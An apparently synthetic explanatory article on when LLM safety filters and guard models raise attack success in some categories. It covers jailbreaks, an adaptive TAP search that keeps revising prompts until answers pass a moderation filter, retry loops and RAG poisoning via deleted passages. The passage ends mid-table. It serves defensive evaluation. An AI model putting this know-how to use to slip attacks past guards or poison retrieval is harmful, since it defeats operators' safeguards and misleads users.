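# Defences that amplify attacks: when a safety filter raises attack success in some categories

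## What a safety filter does and what counts as amplifying an attack

A safety filter is a component that a developer adds to an AI system to make attempts to misuse it fail more often. Most of these systems are chatbots and assistants built on a large language model, a program that answers text with text. People attack them in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model complies with something it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model may follow them when it reads the text. Developers train models to resist both attacks, but the training leaves gaps, and filters are meant to cover some of them.

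On average, most filters lower the share of attacks that succeed. But in some published tests, one kind of attack succeeds more often with the filter than without it. Sometimes the filter causes the rise. In other cases the cause is chance, or a difference between the two test runs that is unrelated to the filter. Telling these cases apart requires fixed definitions, because researchers measure "attack success" in several incompatible ways.

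### Where a defence acts, and what it can do there

The target model is the model that answers the user and that the defence protects. A guard model, or safety classifier, is a separate model that labels a prompt, a document or an answer as safe or unsafe. One example is Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier that reads incoming prompts. Many defences use a fixed rule or a sentence of extra instructions instead of a guard model.

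A defence can act on the user's prompt, on documents the system retrieves to help answer it, or on the answer itself. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Library*, an open-source toolkit for building such defences, has a type of "rail" for each of these points, plus one for calls to outside tools and one that steers how the system prompts the model over a conversation. Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. When a system uses both, an attacker has to get a prompt past the input filter, draw a harmful answer from the model, and get that answer past the output filter. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write this pipeline as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt, in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*.

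Most simply, a defence can block the exchange and return a stock refusal. It can also delete part of the input, as when a retrieval rail drops one suspicious passage and lets the others through, or it can rewrite the input. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that inserts punctuation characters at chosen positions in every prompt, on the theory that jailbreaks, unlike ordinary questions, depend on exact wording. Finally, a defence can add instructions, such as a reminder to the target model to behave responsibly.

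A guard that only blocks cannot raise attack success, given some conditions about how the test is run, because any prompt it lets through reaches the target model exactly as the attacker wrote it. Guards that delete, rewrite or add text give the target model a prompt that the attacker did not write. The new prompt is usually less dangerous, but this is not guaranteed. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak guardrails, makes a similar distinction between static defences, which analyse an input without changing it, and dynamic defences, which alter it.

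### Success rates, baselines and detection rates

Attack success rate is the share of all attack attempts, including those a guard blocked, that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. If a guard blocks 90 prompts out of 100 and 5 of the remaining 10 succeed, the attack success rate is 5%. An evaluator who divides by only the 10 prompts that got through will report 50%. If the rate without the guard was 20%, the guard will then seem to have more than doubled it, when it actually cut successes by three quarters.

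The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is usually another language model, and the threshold for success varies between papers. Wang and colleagues have a judge score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and count only a 5 as a success. Reš and colleagues keep a scale from 0 to 10, because an answer can comply in part. Success rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, and a success rate with a defence means little without an undefended baseline, which uses the same system, attacks and judge but not the defence.

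Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain what has to be the same for two attack success rates to be comparable. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the mix of attacks, the criteria for success, the attacker's resources and how the evaluator combines repeated tries. For example, counting a request as broken if any of several tries works gives a different quantity from the success rate of a single try. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a comparison that would be invalid however many patients took part.

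An attack category is a group of attacks that use the same strategy, such as fake citations or multi-step reasoning chains. A test set can also be divided separately by what the attacker asks for, such as weapons, fraud or malware, and a defence's effect can vary across those groups too.

Detection rate is the share of attack items that the guard flags. A low detection rate does not necessarily mean a high attack success rate. Wang and colleagues ran 315 harmful prompts in Bengali against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the guard model Llama Guard checking the inputs. The guard flagged about 5% of them. Attack success was 4.4% both with and without the guard, because the target model already withheld the harmful answer nearly every time.

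The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags, and it depends heavily on which harmless items the evaluator picks. Xin and colleagues pair each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, which is a stricter test than using everyday questions. Wang and colleagues tested SelfDefend, a guard that uses a second language model to check whether a query is harmful, and found that one version flagged 22.1% of the prompts in a collection of benign prompts that sound toxic. A high false positive rate makes a guard less useful to users. It also makes a low attack success rate less informative, because a guard that blocks nearly everything will block most attacks too.

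### Amplification, category by category

Let U(c) be the attack success rate for category c in the undefended baseline and D(c) the rate for the same category with the defence in place. The change is

Δ(c) = D(c) − U(c).

The defence amplifies attacks in category c when Δ(c) is above zero and the defence caused the difference. Subtraction can show that Δ(c) is positive, but not that the defence is the cause.

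In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding Prompt Guard to Llama-3-8B-Instruct cut the average success rate over nine attacks from 0.237 to 0.163. But the rate rose from 0.130 to 0.170 for one of the nine, TAP, in which a second language model keeps revising its prompt based on the target's replies. Each attack's rate comes from 100 harmful requests, so TAP went from 13 successes to 17. TAP writes new prompts on every run, so the guarded and unguarded systems faced different prompts, and Prompt Guard let 94% of the TAP prompts through. Four extra successes on different prompts are weak evidence that the guard helped the attacker, so this should not count as amplification without a better test.

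The definition applies to a category as a whole, and individual attempts within it can become more or less successful. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven defences around the open model Vicuna-7B, with 100 harmful requests and three repeats of each attack. One defence queries the model on several character-scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a vote. It lowered the success rate from 0.74 to 0.65 against fluent prompts, which a search procedure assembles from ordinary sentences. When attempts were matched by request and repeat, 43 succeeded only without the defence and 15 succeeded only with it. Those 15 don't count as amplification because the success rate for the category fell. The search also ran afresh for each condition, so some of the 15 would probably have had different outcomes in two runs without any defence.

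### How an average can fall while a category rises

Most papers lead with one overall figure, and its relation to the categories is simple arithmetic. Let w(c) be the share of all attempts that belong to category c. The overall success rate is total successes over total attempts, which equals the sum of w(c) times the category's own rate. If both runs use the same attacks, the weights are the same in both, and subtracting gives

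overall change = the sum, over all categories, of w(c) × Δ(c).

Take an invented test of 1,000 attempts.

| Attack category | Attempts | Undefended success | Success with filter | Change (points) | Contribution to overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 500 | 40% | 10% | −30 | −15.0 |
| Fake citations | 300 | 30% | 15% | −15 | −4.5 |
| Multi-step reasoning chains | 200 | 20% | 35% | +15 | +3.0 |
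| All | 1,000 | 33% | 16.5% | −16.5 | −16.5 |

The filter halves the overall success rate, from 330 successes to 165, but over the same attempts, successes with reasoning chains rise from 40 to 70. A reader who sees only the overall figures in the bottom row can't detect this increase.

The bottom row also depends on how many attacks of each kind the evaluator put in the test. If every category rate in the table stays the same, and role-play and fake citations stay in their 5-to-3 proportion, the same filter raises the average once reasoning chains make up more than about 62% of attempts. Published averages depend on similar choices. Wang and colleagues give each of their nine attacks equal weight, although one has 1,000 prompts and several have 100. Weighting by prompts would change Prompt Guard's 0.237 and 0.163 to roughly 0.16 and 0.11. Both weightings are valid, but a deployed system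 will face a different mix of attacks.

If the two runs contain different mixes of attacks, the identity no longer holds. Average attack success can then rise even though it fell in every category, because the defended run contained a larger share of strong attacks.

### A guard that misses a category

Two other patterns are often mistaken for amplification. The more common one is a guard that fails to detect some kind of attack. One defence that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested is a likelihood filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It blocked every jailbreak prompt that appended a string of near-gibberish to the request, reducing attack success from 0.32 to 0.00. It blocked none of the fluent prompts, where success was 0.74 without the filter and 0.72 with it. Xin and colleagues found a similar gap in GradSafe, a detector that uses a model's internal gradients.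 With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, it flagged 97% of the prompts from one automated attack generator and none of the prompts that disguise a request as a code-completion task.

An operator who relied on either filter to block an attack it doesn't stop would be badly exposed, but no more than with no filter. This isn't amplification, because Δ(c) is about zero and amplification requires it to be positive.

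A defence with about zero effect will sometimes appear to raise attack success slightly. Alotaibi and Ahmed report a success rate of 0.75 for fluent attacks against a system with a prompt that primes the model to refuse, and 0.74 with no defence. The 95% interval around the undefended figure runs from 0.69 to 0.79, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Each search against a defended system also started from the prompts that the undefended search had ended with and continued optimising, which gave the attacker strictly more effort on the defended side. As they point out, a defended figure can therefore exceed the undefended one without the defence having made anything worse.

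### A category that gains only relative to others

The other pattern is harder to spot because the headline number does go up. In *Voices Across Registers*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks in vernacular styles, which place a harmful request inside a request for a short scene in a fan fiction genre, such as a screenplay. They compared twelve of these styles with six existing attack templates as baselines, using 290 harmful requests and eight target models. They counted an answer as a successful attack if at least two of four judges marked it as one. They then repeated the test with Self-Reminder, a defence that adds a short safety reminder to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text.

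| | No defence | With safety reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Vernacular prompts, average success | 0.731 | 0.337 |
| Baseline prompts, average success | 0.278 | 0.080 |
| Vernacular-to-baseline ratio, averaged over models | 3.11 | 6.31 |

The reminder did not amplify attacks by the definition above, because both success rates fell, on average and on every one of the eight models. Luo and colleagues present it as a defence that widens the gap, which is true in relative terms, since the ratio doubled. The reminder lowered the success rate of vernacular prompts by 39 percentage points and that of baseline prompts by 20, but it removed a smaller share of vernacular successes (54%) than of baseline ones (71%).

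The doubling is partly due to how the ratios were averaged. The figures 3.11 and 6.31 are means of eight separate ratios, and a ratio rises sharply when its denominator gets small. On Qwen3.5-4B, a reminder of a sentence or two halved vernacular success, from 0.902 to 0.449, and cut baseline success from 0.198 to 0.029. Both are large improvements, but the model's ratio rose from 4.56 to 15.48 because baseline success fell proportionally further. Dividing the average rates instead gives a smaller rise, from 2.63 to 4.21. Gemini-2.5-Pro's ratio fell, from 2.15 to 1.83. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the individual ratios are probably less stable than two decimal places suggest.

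Luo and colleagues found similar results with SmoothLLM, which votes over ten altered copies of the prompt. Average success fell to 0.479 for vernacular prompts and 0.132 for baseline ones, again with a drop on every model, while the average ratio between them rose to 6.75. An attacker already using the vernacular style therefore did worse under either defence than with none. Luo and colleagues conclude that such defences steer attackers toward the vernacular style. They may be right, but this is a prediction about which attack people will choose.

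## When a filter cannot raise attack success, and which conditions must fail

A short proof shows that, under certain conditions, a guard that only blocks cannot raise attack success. The proof is useful mainly for those conditions, because any real amplification must violate at least one of them.

### The blocking-only case

Take one attack prompt, i, and let u(i) be the probability that it succeeds in the undefended baseline. Let b(i) be 1 if the guard blocks the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. If the guard blocks, the attacker gets a stock refusal and the attack fails. Otherwise the target model receives the same prompt as before, and the attack succeeds with the same probability as before. Therefore

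defended success on i = u(i) × (1 − b(i)).

This is never larger than u(i). A category's success rate is the average over its prompts, so D(c) cannot exceed U(c), however badly the guard performs. The formula also covers filters that screen answers, if b(i) is the probability that the filter blocks a successful answer to prompt i.

A guard reduces attack success by the share of attempts that it blocks and that would otherwise have succeeded. Blocking an attack that the target model would have refused anyway raises the guard's detection rate but does not reduce attack success.

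Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested guards that either return a fixed refusal or forward the input unchanged. In one test they wrote harmful requests as images, so two text-only guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard, received only a placeholder sentence and blocked nothing. Attack success against the open model Pixtral-12B was 60% with no guard, and 59% and 61% with these two guards. A guard that changed nothing cannot have caused the one-point increase, which probably came from random variation in the model's answers or the judge's verdicts.

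### The conditions, and what breaks them

| Condition | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| The defence does not edit the input | Deleting retrieved documents, rewriting the prompt, or voting over altered copies |
| The defence adds no text | Safety reminders and other added instructions |
| Each attack gets one attempt | Regenerating an answer until the filter accepts one, or letting the attacker try again |
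| Both runs use the same attacks | Attackers who adapt to the guard, or attacks that exist only because there is a guard |
| Both runs use the same judge | Changing the judge, or using one that declines to grade some answers |
| Both runs use the same denominator | Counting only the attacks that got past the guard |

The formula also assumes that the target model stays the same, so it does not cover defensive training. Editing, added text and regeneration can actually raise attack success, but a different judge or denominator can only make it appear to rise.

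The formula also holds only if blocking ends the exchange. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) describes a guard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with outside tools. The guard withholds suspicious tool results, and the agent continues the task without them. In the paper's tests, this cut attack success by 75 to 77 percentage points on three target models. But because the agent works from an edited input, the formula does not guarantee that such a guard is harmless in every category.

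Even when the guard only blocks, attack success depends on the number of attempts. Dingeto and Leeney found that letting the attacker retry raised attack success by 13.6 points over a single try. An evaluator who allowed retries against the defended system but not against the baseline could mistake an increase of that size for an effect of the guard.

The condition about using the same attacks is harder to meet, because many attacks use the system's responses to guide their search for a prompt. Any prompt that succeeds against a blocking-only guard would also succeed without it, so an attacker who could try every prompt would gain nothing from the guard. But a real search tries only some prompts, and the guard changes the feedback it gets. Xin and colleagues tested this with TAP, the attack that keeps revising its prompt, against Mistral-7B behind OpenAI's moderation filter. Standard TAP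 stops once a judge gives the model's answer the top score, without checking whether the filter would let it through. They built an adaptive version that continues until an answer satisfies the judge and passes the filter.

| Attack and system | Success rate |
|---|---|
| TAP, no filter | 97.6% |
| Standard TAP, with filter | 28.4% |
| Adaptive TAP, with filter | 88.3% |

The adaptive attack took more iterations on average (3.42 instead of 2.03) and still succeeded less often than TAP did with no filter. The filter therefore did not amplify TAP, but it protected far less against the adaptive attack than against the standard one.

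An evaluator can also violate this condition in a way that favours the guard. Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful requests with encodings and tested WildGuard in two ways. It blocked 28 to 30 of 100 attacks when it read the encoded prompts, as a deployed guard would. It blocked 98 when they gave it the plain requests, which a deployed guard would not have, and attack success fell to 1%, from between 25% and 48%.

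*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark since renamed *JailbreakRadar*, shows how much a change of judge can matter. It compared three automatic judges with human labels on 640 model responses. A GPT-4 judge that answers three separate questions about each response matched the human labels 94.84% of the time, compared with 75.63% for string matching and 67.03% for a judge model that gives a single label. String matching usually looks for standard refusal phrases, so it could count blocked attacks as successes if a guard's own refusal message is worded differently.

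### Success among the attacks that got through

The size of the error from using the wrong denominator depends on which attacks the guard blocks. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 attacks, and 40 succeed without a guard. The guard blocks 50 of the 100, including 10 of the 40 that had succeeded.

| | Would have succeeded | Would have failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Let through | 30 | 20 | 50 |
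| All | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Attack success falls from 40% to 30%, so an attacker does worse against this guard than against no guard. But among the 50 attacks that the guard let through, 30 succeed, which is 60%. This is higher than the baseline because the guard is a poor one, which blocked two thirds of the attacks that would have failed but only a quarter of those that would have succeeded.

The same thing happens with real filters. Xin and colleagues ran GradSafe, the gradient-based detector, on TAP prompts aimed at Mistral-7B. Without the filter, 98 of 100 attacks succeeded. GradSafe let 11 through, and all 11 succeeded, so the success rate among attacks that got through rose from 98% to 100% while the overall attack success rate fell to 11%. Llama Guard lowered both rates against ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and nests it inside another task. Successes fell from 84 to 10,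 and the rate among the 15 attacks that got through was 67%. A guard that cuts attack success by nearly 90% can therefore raise or lower the success rate among attacks that get through.

### Bypass rate and pass rate

Bypass rate is another figure that readers can confuse with attack success. Chu and colleagues define the two over the same denominator, m, the total number of jailbreak prompts:

bypass rate = b / m, where b is the number of prompts that pass the defence

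attack success rate = n / m, where n is the number of prompts that succeed.

A prompt can get past a guard and still fail, because the target model may refuse it or give a useless answer. Chu and colleagues ran 17 attack methods on 160 forbidden questions against eight models, then repeated the test with eight defences. One method, which combines an encoding with instructions about the form of the answer, had a bypass rate of 1.00 against four of the defences, but its average success rate was 0.22, the same as with no defence.

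The bypass rate multiplied by the undefended success rate equals the defended success rate only if the guard is equally likely to block successful and unsuccessful attacks. In the invented example above, the product is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, but the defended rate is 0.30.

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, TAP's attack success rose slightly when Prompt Guard was added. Chu and colleagues also tested this combination, and their average attack success rate over eight models fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Where a guard blocked nothing, their rates with and without it agree to two decimal places. This suggests that they applied the guards to one stored set of attacks and answers, which would remove random variation between runs.

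In their main tables, Xin and colleagues report what they call the pass rate, which is close to a bypass rate. It is the share of attack prompts for which neither filter raised an alarm, whether or not the answer was harmful, even though their definition of a successful attack requires a harmful answer. They print the attack success rate without a filter beside it and mark a cell in red when the pass rate is higher.

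A red cell does not show amplification, though it looks as if it does. In one red cell, the target is Qwen2.5-7B, the filter is OpenAI's moderation service and the attack is DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction. The attack never succeeded without a filter, so the pass rate of 0.27 means that the filter let through 27% of exchanges that didn't help the attacker.

The two published figures, the undefended success rate and the filter's pass rate, limit the defended success rate, provided the filter screened the same attacks and answers. A success has to be harmful and pass the filter, so the defended rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two figures. It cannot be lower than their sum minus 1. For TAP against Mistral-7B with OpenAI's filter, the undefended success rate is 0.98 and the pass rate is 0.28, so the defended rate lies between 0.26 and 0.28. For AutoDAN, an automated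 prompt search, against Llama-2-7B with the same filter, the figures are 0.17 and 0.57, so the defended rate could be anything from 0 to 0.17.

### Retrying until the filter accepts an answer

When an output filter rejects an answer, some systems keep generating new answers until it accepts one. The user then always receives an accepted answer, so the attack success rate equals the success rate among accepted answers. That rate is misleading for a guard that blocks rejected answers without replacing them.

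Fix one attack prompt. Let p be the share of the model's answers to it that are harmful, d the filter's detection rate on harmful answers and f its false positive rate on harmless ones. Assume that each new answer is an independent draw. On any draw,

- the model gives a harmful answer and the filter accepts it with probability p(1 − d)
- the model gives a harmless answer and the filter accepts it with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).

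Rejected draws lead to another try, so they drop out of the calculation. The probability that the final answer is harmful is

q = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × (1 − d) / (1 − f).

If the filter in a retry loop rejects a fraction d of harmful answers and a fraction f of harmless ones, it multiplies the odds of a harmful final answer by (1 − d)/(1 − f). The loop amplifies an attack when this factor is above 1, which happens exactly when the filter rejects harmless answers more often than harmful ones (f > d).

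Suppose each draw is harmful with probability p = 0.30, and the filter rejects harmful draws with probability d = 0.20 and harmless ones with probability f = 0.40. A draw is then harmful and accepted with probability 0.24, and harmless and accepted with probability 0.42. If the system retries until a draw is accepted, the final answer is harmful with probability 0.24/0.66, or about 0.36, compared with 0.30 without the filter. If the system instead refused after the first rejection, the filter would lower that probability to 0.24.

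Most real systems would limit the number of tries. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a closely related problem, in which a system draws N answers to a maths or coding question and submits one that a verifier has accepted. The algebra is the same with "harmful" in place of "correct". If s is the probability that the filter accepts a draw, the final answer is harmful with probability

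q × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

| Maximum tries | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| 1 | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| 2 | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| 3 | 35% | 61% | 4% |
| No limit | 36% | 64% | 0% |

One retry is enough to raise attack success above the baseline in this example. The table assumes that the system refuses when it runs out of tries. If it returned its last draft instead, it would give a harmful answer 34% of the time with two tries.

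Iyengar's formula never decreases as N grows, so extra tries reduce a filter's protection even when the filter is good. With p = 0.30, d = 0.80 and f = 0.10, a single try gives a harmful answer 6% of the time, and unlimited retries give one about 9% of the time. That is still far below 30%, so the loop doesn't amplify the attack.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier found the same limit in code generation, where a system keeps writing programs until one passes its tests. If the tests sometimes pass a wrong program, resampling does not make that error less likely, so the system's accuracy has a ceiling however much computing it uses.

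Having several filters vote may not help, because they often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Majority voting can raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong, if it increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. That condition held on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

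### Whether real filters have f above d

The odds rule applies to one prompt at a time, and rates pooled over many prompts can mislead. For example, a filter that reacts only to topic might reject 90% of answers on a sensitive topic, where 80% of the model's answers are harmful, and 10% on another topic, where 20% are harmful. With equal numbers of prompts on each topic, the filter rejects 74% of harmful answers and 26% of harmless ones, so it seems to tell them apart. But within each topic it rejects harmful and harmless answers equally often, so unlimited retries leave the share of harmful answers at 80% and 20%.

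Most measured filters have d well above f. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested two language models as guardrails for agents that load skills, which are files of instructions that an attacker may have tampered with. At each step, the guardrail decided whether to allow the agent's next action. The test covered 200 runs and two types of attack.

| Guardrail | Attack type | Successful attacks blocked (d) | Other runs blocked (f) | Odds multiplier in a retry loop |
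|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | FPP | 96% | 42% | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | SMP | 88% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Sonnet 5 | FPP | 64% | 26% | 0.49 |
| Sonnet 5 | SMP | 56% | 14% | 0.51 |

The multipliers come from applying the odds rule to the published rates, because *SkillHarm* did not test a retry loop. All four are well below 1, even though GPT-5.6 Terra blocked about 40% of the runs in which no attack succeeded.

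Dingeto and Leeney report that a guard from ProtectAI flagged harmless items more often (13.6%) than attacks hidden in tool results (9.8%). Dingeto and Leeney work at StackOne, which developed a competing guard, so an independent replication would be useful. ProtectAI's guard also screens tool results, not answers, and they did not test it in a retry loop. An output filter with those two rates would multiply the odds of harm by 1.04, raising a 30% harmful share to about 31%. An evaluator would need a very large test to detect so small a change.

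Larger effects would need a filter that misses one kind of attack while still rejecting many harmless answers. A filter with good average rates can do this in a single category. GradSafe, for example, missed the prompts disguised as code completion but still flagged 12% of harmless prompts in the tests by Xin and colleagues. A retry loop depends on rates for answers rather than prompts, but the same pattern could occur there. An attack might draw harmful answers in an encoded form that the filter can't read, while the model's refusals mention the forbidden topic in plain language and trigger the filter. The loop would then discard the refusals and keep the harmful answers. None of these studies put a guard in a retry loop and measured attack success, so amplification by retrying has so far been derived mathematically but not observed.

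## Filters that delete retrieved documents

Many AI assistants search the web or a private document collection before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system splits documents into short passages, and a retriever picks the ones that look most relevant to the question. Often a second model, the reranker, reorders them. The target model writes its answer from the top few, so anyone who can publish a page that the retriever picks can influence the answer.

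Some website owners deliberately rewrite their pages so that AI search systems make more use of them, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Much of it is ordinary marketing, but the same techniques can carry a false claim into an answer. A guard model that screens retrieved passages may delete the false page, but it may also delete honest pages by mistake. The proof that a blocking-only guard cannot raise attack success doesn't apply here, because the target model still answers from the remaining passages.

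### How deleting a passage can help a false claim

Suppose the target model receives seven passages about a disputed fact. Three repeat a false claim and four contradict it. If the guard deletes one contradicting passage and nothing else, three passages remain on each side. The attacker's text is unchanged, but there is less evidence against it.

Let F be the number of false passages and H the number that contradict them. If the guard deletes a share d of the false passages and a share f of the contradicting ones, the ratio of false to contradicting passages becomes

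F(1 − d) / H(1 − f) = F/H × (1 − d)/(1 − f).

The odds multiplier for a retry loop also applies to deletion filters, with passages in place of draft answers. Deletion shifts the evidence towards the false claim when f is larger than d. In a retry loop the multiplier gives the odds of a harmful answer directly, but here it gives only the balance of the evidence. The target model's answer doesn't depend only on how many passages support each claim. The model may give one detailed passage more weight than four vague ones, or ignore them all and rely on its training.

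The multiplier is also an average over many questions. Each question has only a few passages, so a guard that helps on average can still make some answers worse. Suppose a question has one false passage and four that contradict it, and the guard deletes the false passage with probability 50% and each of the others with probability 10%. Half the time, the guard removes the attack completely. But about 17% of the time, it leaves the false passage in place and deletes at least one that contradicts it.

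The same guard can lower attack success in one category and raise it in another. Honest passages are much the same whatever style the attacker uses, so the guard deletes them at about the same rate, but the rate at which it deletes false passages depends heavily on the style. Suppose the guard in this example catches half of the false passages that use fake citations and none of those that use chains of reasoning. For fake citations the multiplier is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, which shifts the evidence against the attacker. For reasoning chains it is 1/0.9, or 1.11, which shifts the evidence in the attacker's favour. A guard that deletes passages can therefore raise attack success in a category it misses, whereas a guard that only blocks has no effect there.

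Guards trained on safety categories such as violence or self-harm could be especially prone to this, since they react to a passage's topic and wording rather than its truth. Such a guard may rate a page describing injuries from a fake remedy as less safe than the page selling the remedy.

### How far answers follow the balance of passages

The argument holds only if the mix of retrieved passages affects target models' answers, and two studies measured how attack success changes with that mix. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) used PoisonedRAG, an existing attack that plants passages that each assert a chosen wrong answer to a specific question. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 100 questions from each of two question sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, using five retrieved passages per question. As the number of planted passages per question increased from one to five, the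 number of responses containing the chosen wrong answer rose from 60 to 96 on HotpotQA and from 64 to 92 on Natural Questions.

However, a single planted passage was often enough for the attack to succeed. Of the 60 HotpotQA successes with one planted passage, 57 recurred when the target model saw only that passage. Dahal and Xiong did not repeat this test on the 40 questions where the attack had failed. Those questions are the relevant ones for a filter that deletes documents, because honest passages may have stopped the attack.

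In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack against a defended system and varied the share of false passages more finely. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when one of the five passages was false and 42% when two were. If success rises this steeply with the share of false passages, deleting even one or two genuine passages could noticeably increase it.

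They also note that a system can lose legitimate passages even without a filter. Large collections use approximate search, which is faster than comparing the question with every passage but misses some good matches. It rarely misses planted passages, because they sit very close to the question. In their tests, the fastest setting found only 72% of the passages that an exhaustive search would return. By their formula, this raises the share of a single false passage among five from 0.20 to about 0.26.

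### A benchmark that tested guards against search manipulation

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) appears to show a guard amplifying attacks by deleting retrieved documents, an effect it calls "defense-as-amplifier". The benchmark has 247 queries on 17 kinds of topic, most commonly medicine and law. For each query, a language model rewrote one source document in two ways. The fact-preserving rewrite applies GEO techniques but leaves every claim unchanged. The fact-distorting rewrite uses similar techniques to push a specific false claim, which appears in at least three places. Together with the clean version, these rewrites give each query three conditions, so an evaluator can tell whether a guard reacts to false content or only to optimised writing.

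The rewrites had to pass a quality check on length, fluency, naturalness and similarity to the original, which was meant to imitate an attacker who discards clumsy attempts. Each distorting rewrite combined at least two of eight attack categories.

The targets were Gemma-4-31B, Qwen-3.5-35B and Llama-4-Scout, all open models. A judge model, Opus, scored each answer 0 if it did not adopt the false claim, 0.5 if it partly did and 1 if it fully did. The benchmark's attack success rate is the average of these scores, so two partial successes count the same as one full success.

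To validate the judge, two people scored 150 answers on the same scale. They agreed with each other on 123 answers, and Opus agreed with the first person on 124 and the second on 137. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73 between the two people, 0.74 between Opus and the first person, and 0.87 between Opus and the second. No disagreement was larger than one step. This is good agreement for a difficult judgement, but all 150 answers came from undefended runs, so the check did not test whether the judge is equally reliable on answers written with a guard in place.

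The benchmark tested four defences. IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3 are general safety classifiers, used here to delete any retrieved passages they flagged. NeMo Self-Check Fact-Checking, from NVIDIA's toolkit, checks whether the retrieved passages support the finished answer and blocks the answer if they don't. C-GEO Guard, a small classifier built for the benchmark, deletes passages that closely resemble known examples of the eight attack categories.

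| Defence | Gemma-4 | Qwen-3.5 | Llama-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 55.9% | 54.7% | 55.7% |
| Granite Guardian | 51.4% | 53.8% | 56.9% | 54.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.8% | 51.4% | 54.3% | 52.5% |
| NeMo self-check | 50.2% | 52.0% | 0.4% | 51.1% (without Llama-4) |
| C-GEO Guard | 30.6% | 29.4% | 27.5% | 29.2% |

Of the twelve defended results, only Granite Guardian's on Llama-4 shows higher attack success than the undefended baseline. With the filter, 74 queries had a worse outcome than in the undefended run and 57 had a better one. Of the 74, 29 went from failed attacks to partial or full successes, and 45 went from partial to full successes. The paper attributes the increase to Granite Guardian deleting honest passages that contradicted the false claim.

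Averaged over the three models, Granite Guardian lowered attack success by 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from a 0.7-point increase to a 4.0-point decrease. Llama Guard 3 lowered it by 3.2 points, and its interval excludes zero. Both effects are small because the guards rarely flagged anything. Granite Guardian flagged 0.61% of passages in the attacked condition and 0.43% in the clean condition, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.83% and 0.65%. Neither guard was designed to detect false claims, and a fluent page about a legitimate topic contains little that a safety classifier would flag.

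With the NeMo check, almost no attacks succeeded on Llama-4, but the check also blocked 98.4% of clean queries, and accuracy on clean queries fell from 82.4% to 1.8%. The paper attributes this to an incompatibility between Llama-4 and the format of the check's prompt. On Qwen-3.5, the check worked normally but blocked more clean queries (12) than attacked ones (8). When an answer repeats a false claim from a retrieved page, the retrieved text supports that answer, so this kind of check is unlikely to reject it.

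### The benchmark's own guard

C-GEO Guard lowered attack success from 55.7% to 29.2%, a relative drop of 47.6%, and left accuracy on clean and fact-preserving queries almost unchanged on average. It flagged about 10.3% of passages in the attacked condition, but 2.3% in the clean condition and 2.2% in the fact-preserving one, so it reacts to something more specific than optimised writing.

The model card for *C-GEO Guard* gives two possible thresholds, and a separate calibration set gives the rates at each. Applying the odds rule to those rates gives the last column.

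| Threshold | False passages deleted (d) | Clean passages deleted (f) | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (used in the main tests) | 64.6% | 2.6% | 0.36 |
| 0.84 | 89.5% | 10.7% | 0.12 |

The lower threshold leaves a better balance of evidence on average, even though it deletes four times as many clean passages as the higher one. But it creates more risk in any category that the guard misses. With d at zero, the multiplier would be 1.12 at the lower threshold and 1.03 at the higher one.

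The guard was trained on different queries from those in the test, but the attacks in both followed the same template. When a different model, GPT 5.5, wrote the distorting pages from that template, the guard worked even better on Qwen-3.5, with a relative reduction of 60.4%. With an independently written template, the reduction fell to 32.0%. Real attackers would presumably vary their methods more. According to the model card, the classifier is also "not a general factuality checker".

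### Results by attack category

The benchmark also reports attack success for each of its eight categories, averaged over the target models. The two of particular interest here are multi-hop rewriting, which leads the reader to the false claim through a series of linked steps, and structured formatting, which lays text out so that an AI system can extract it easily.

| Attack category | Queries | No defence | Granite Guardian | C-GEO Guard |
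|---|---|---|---|---|
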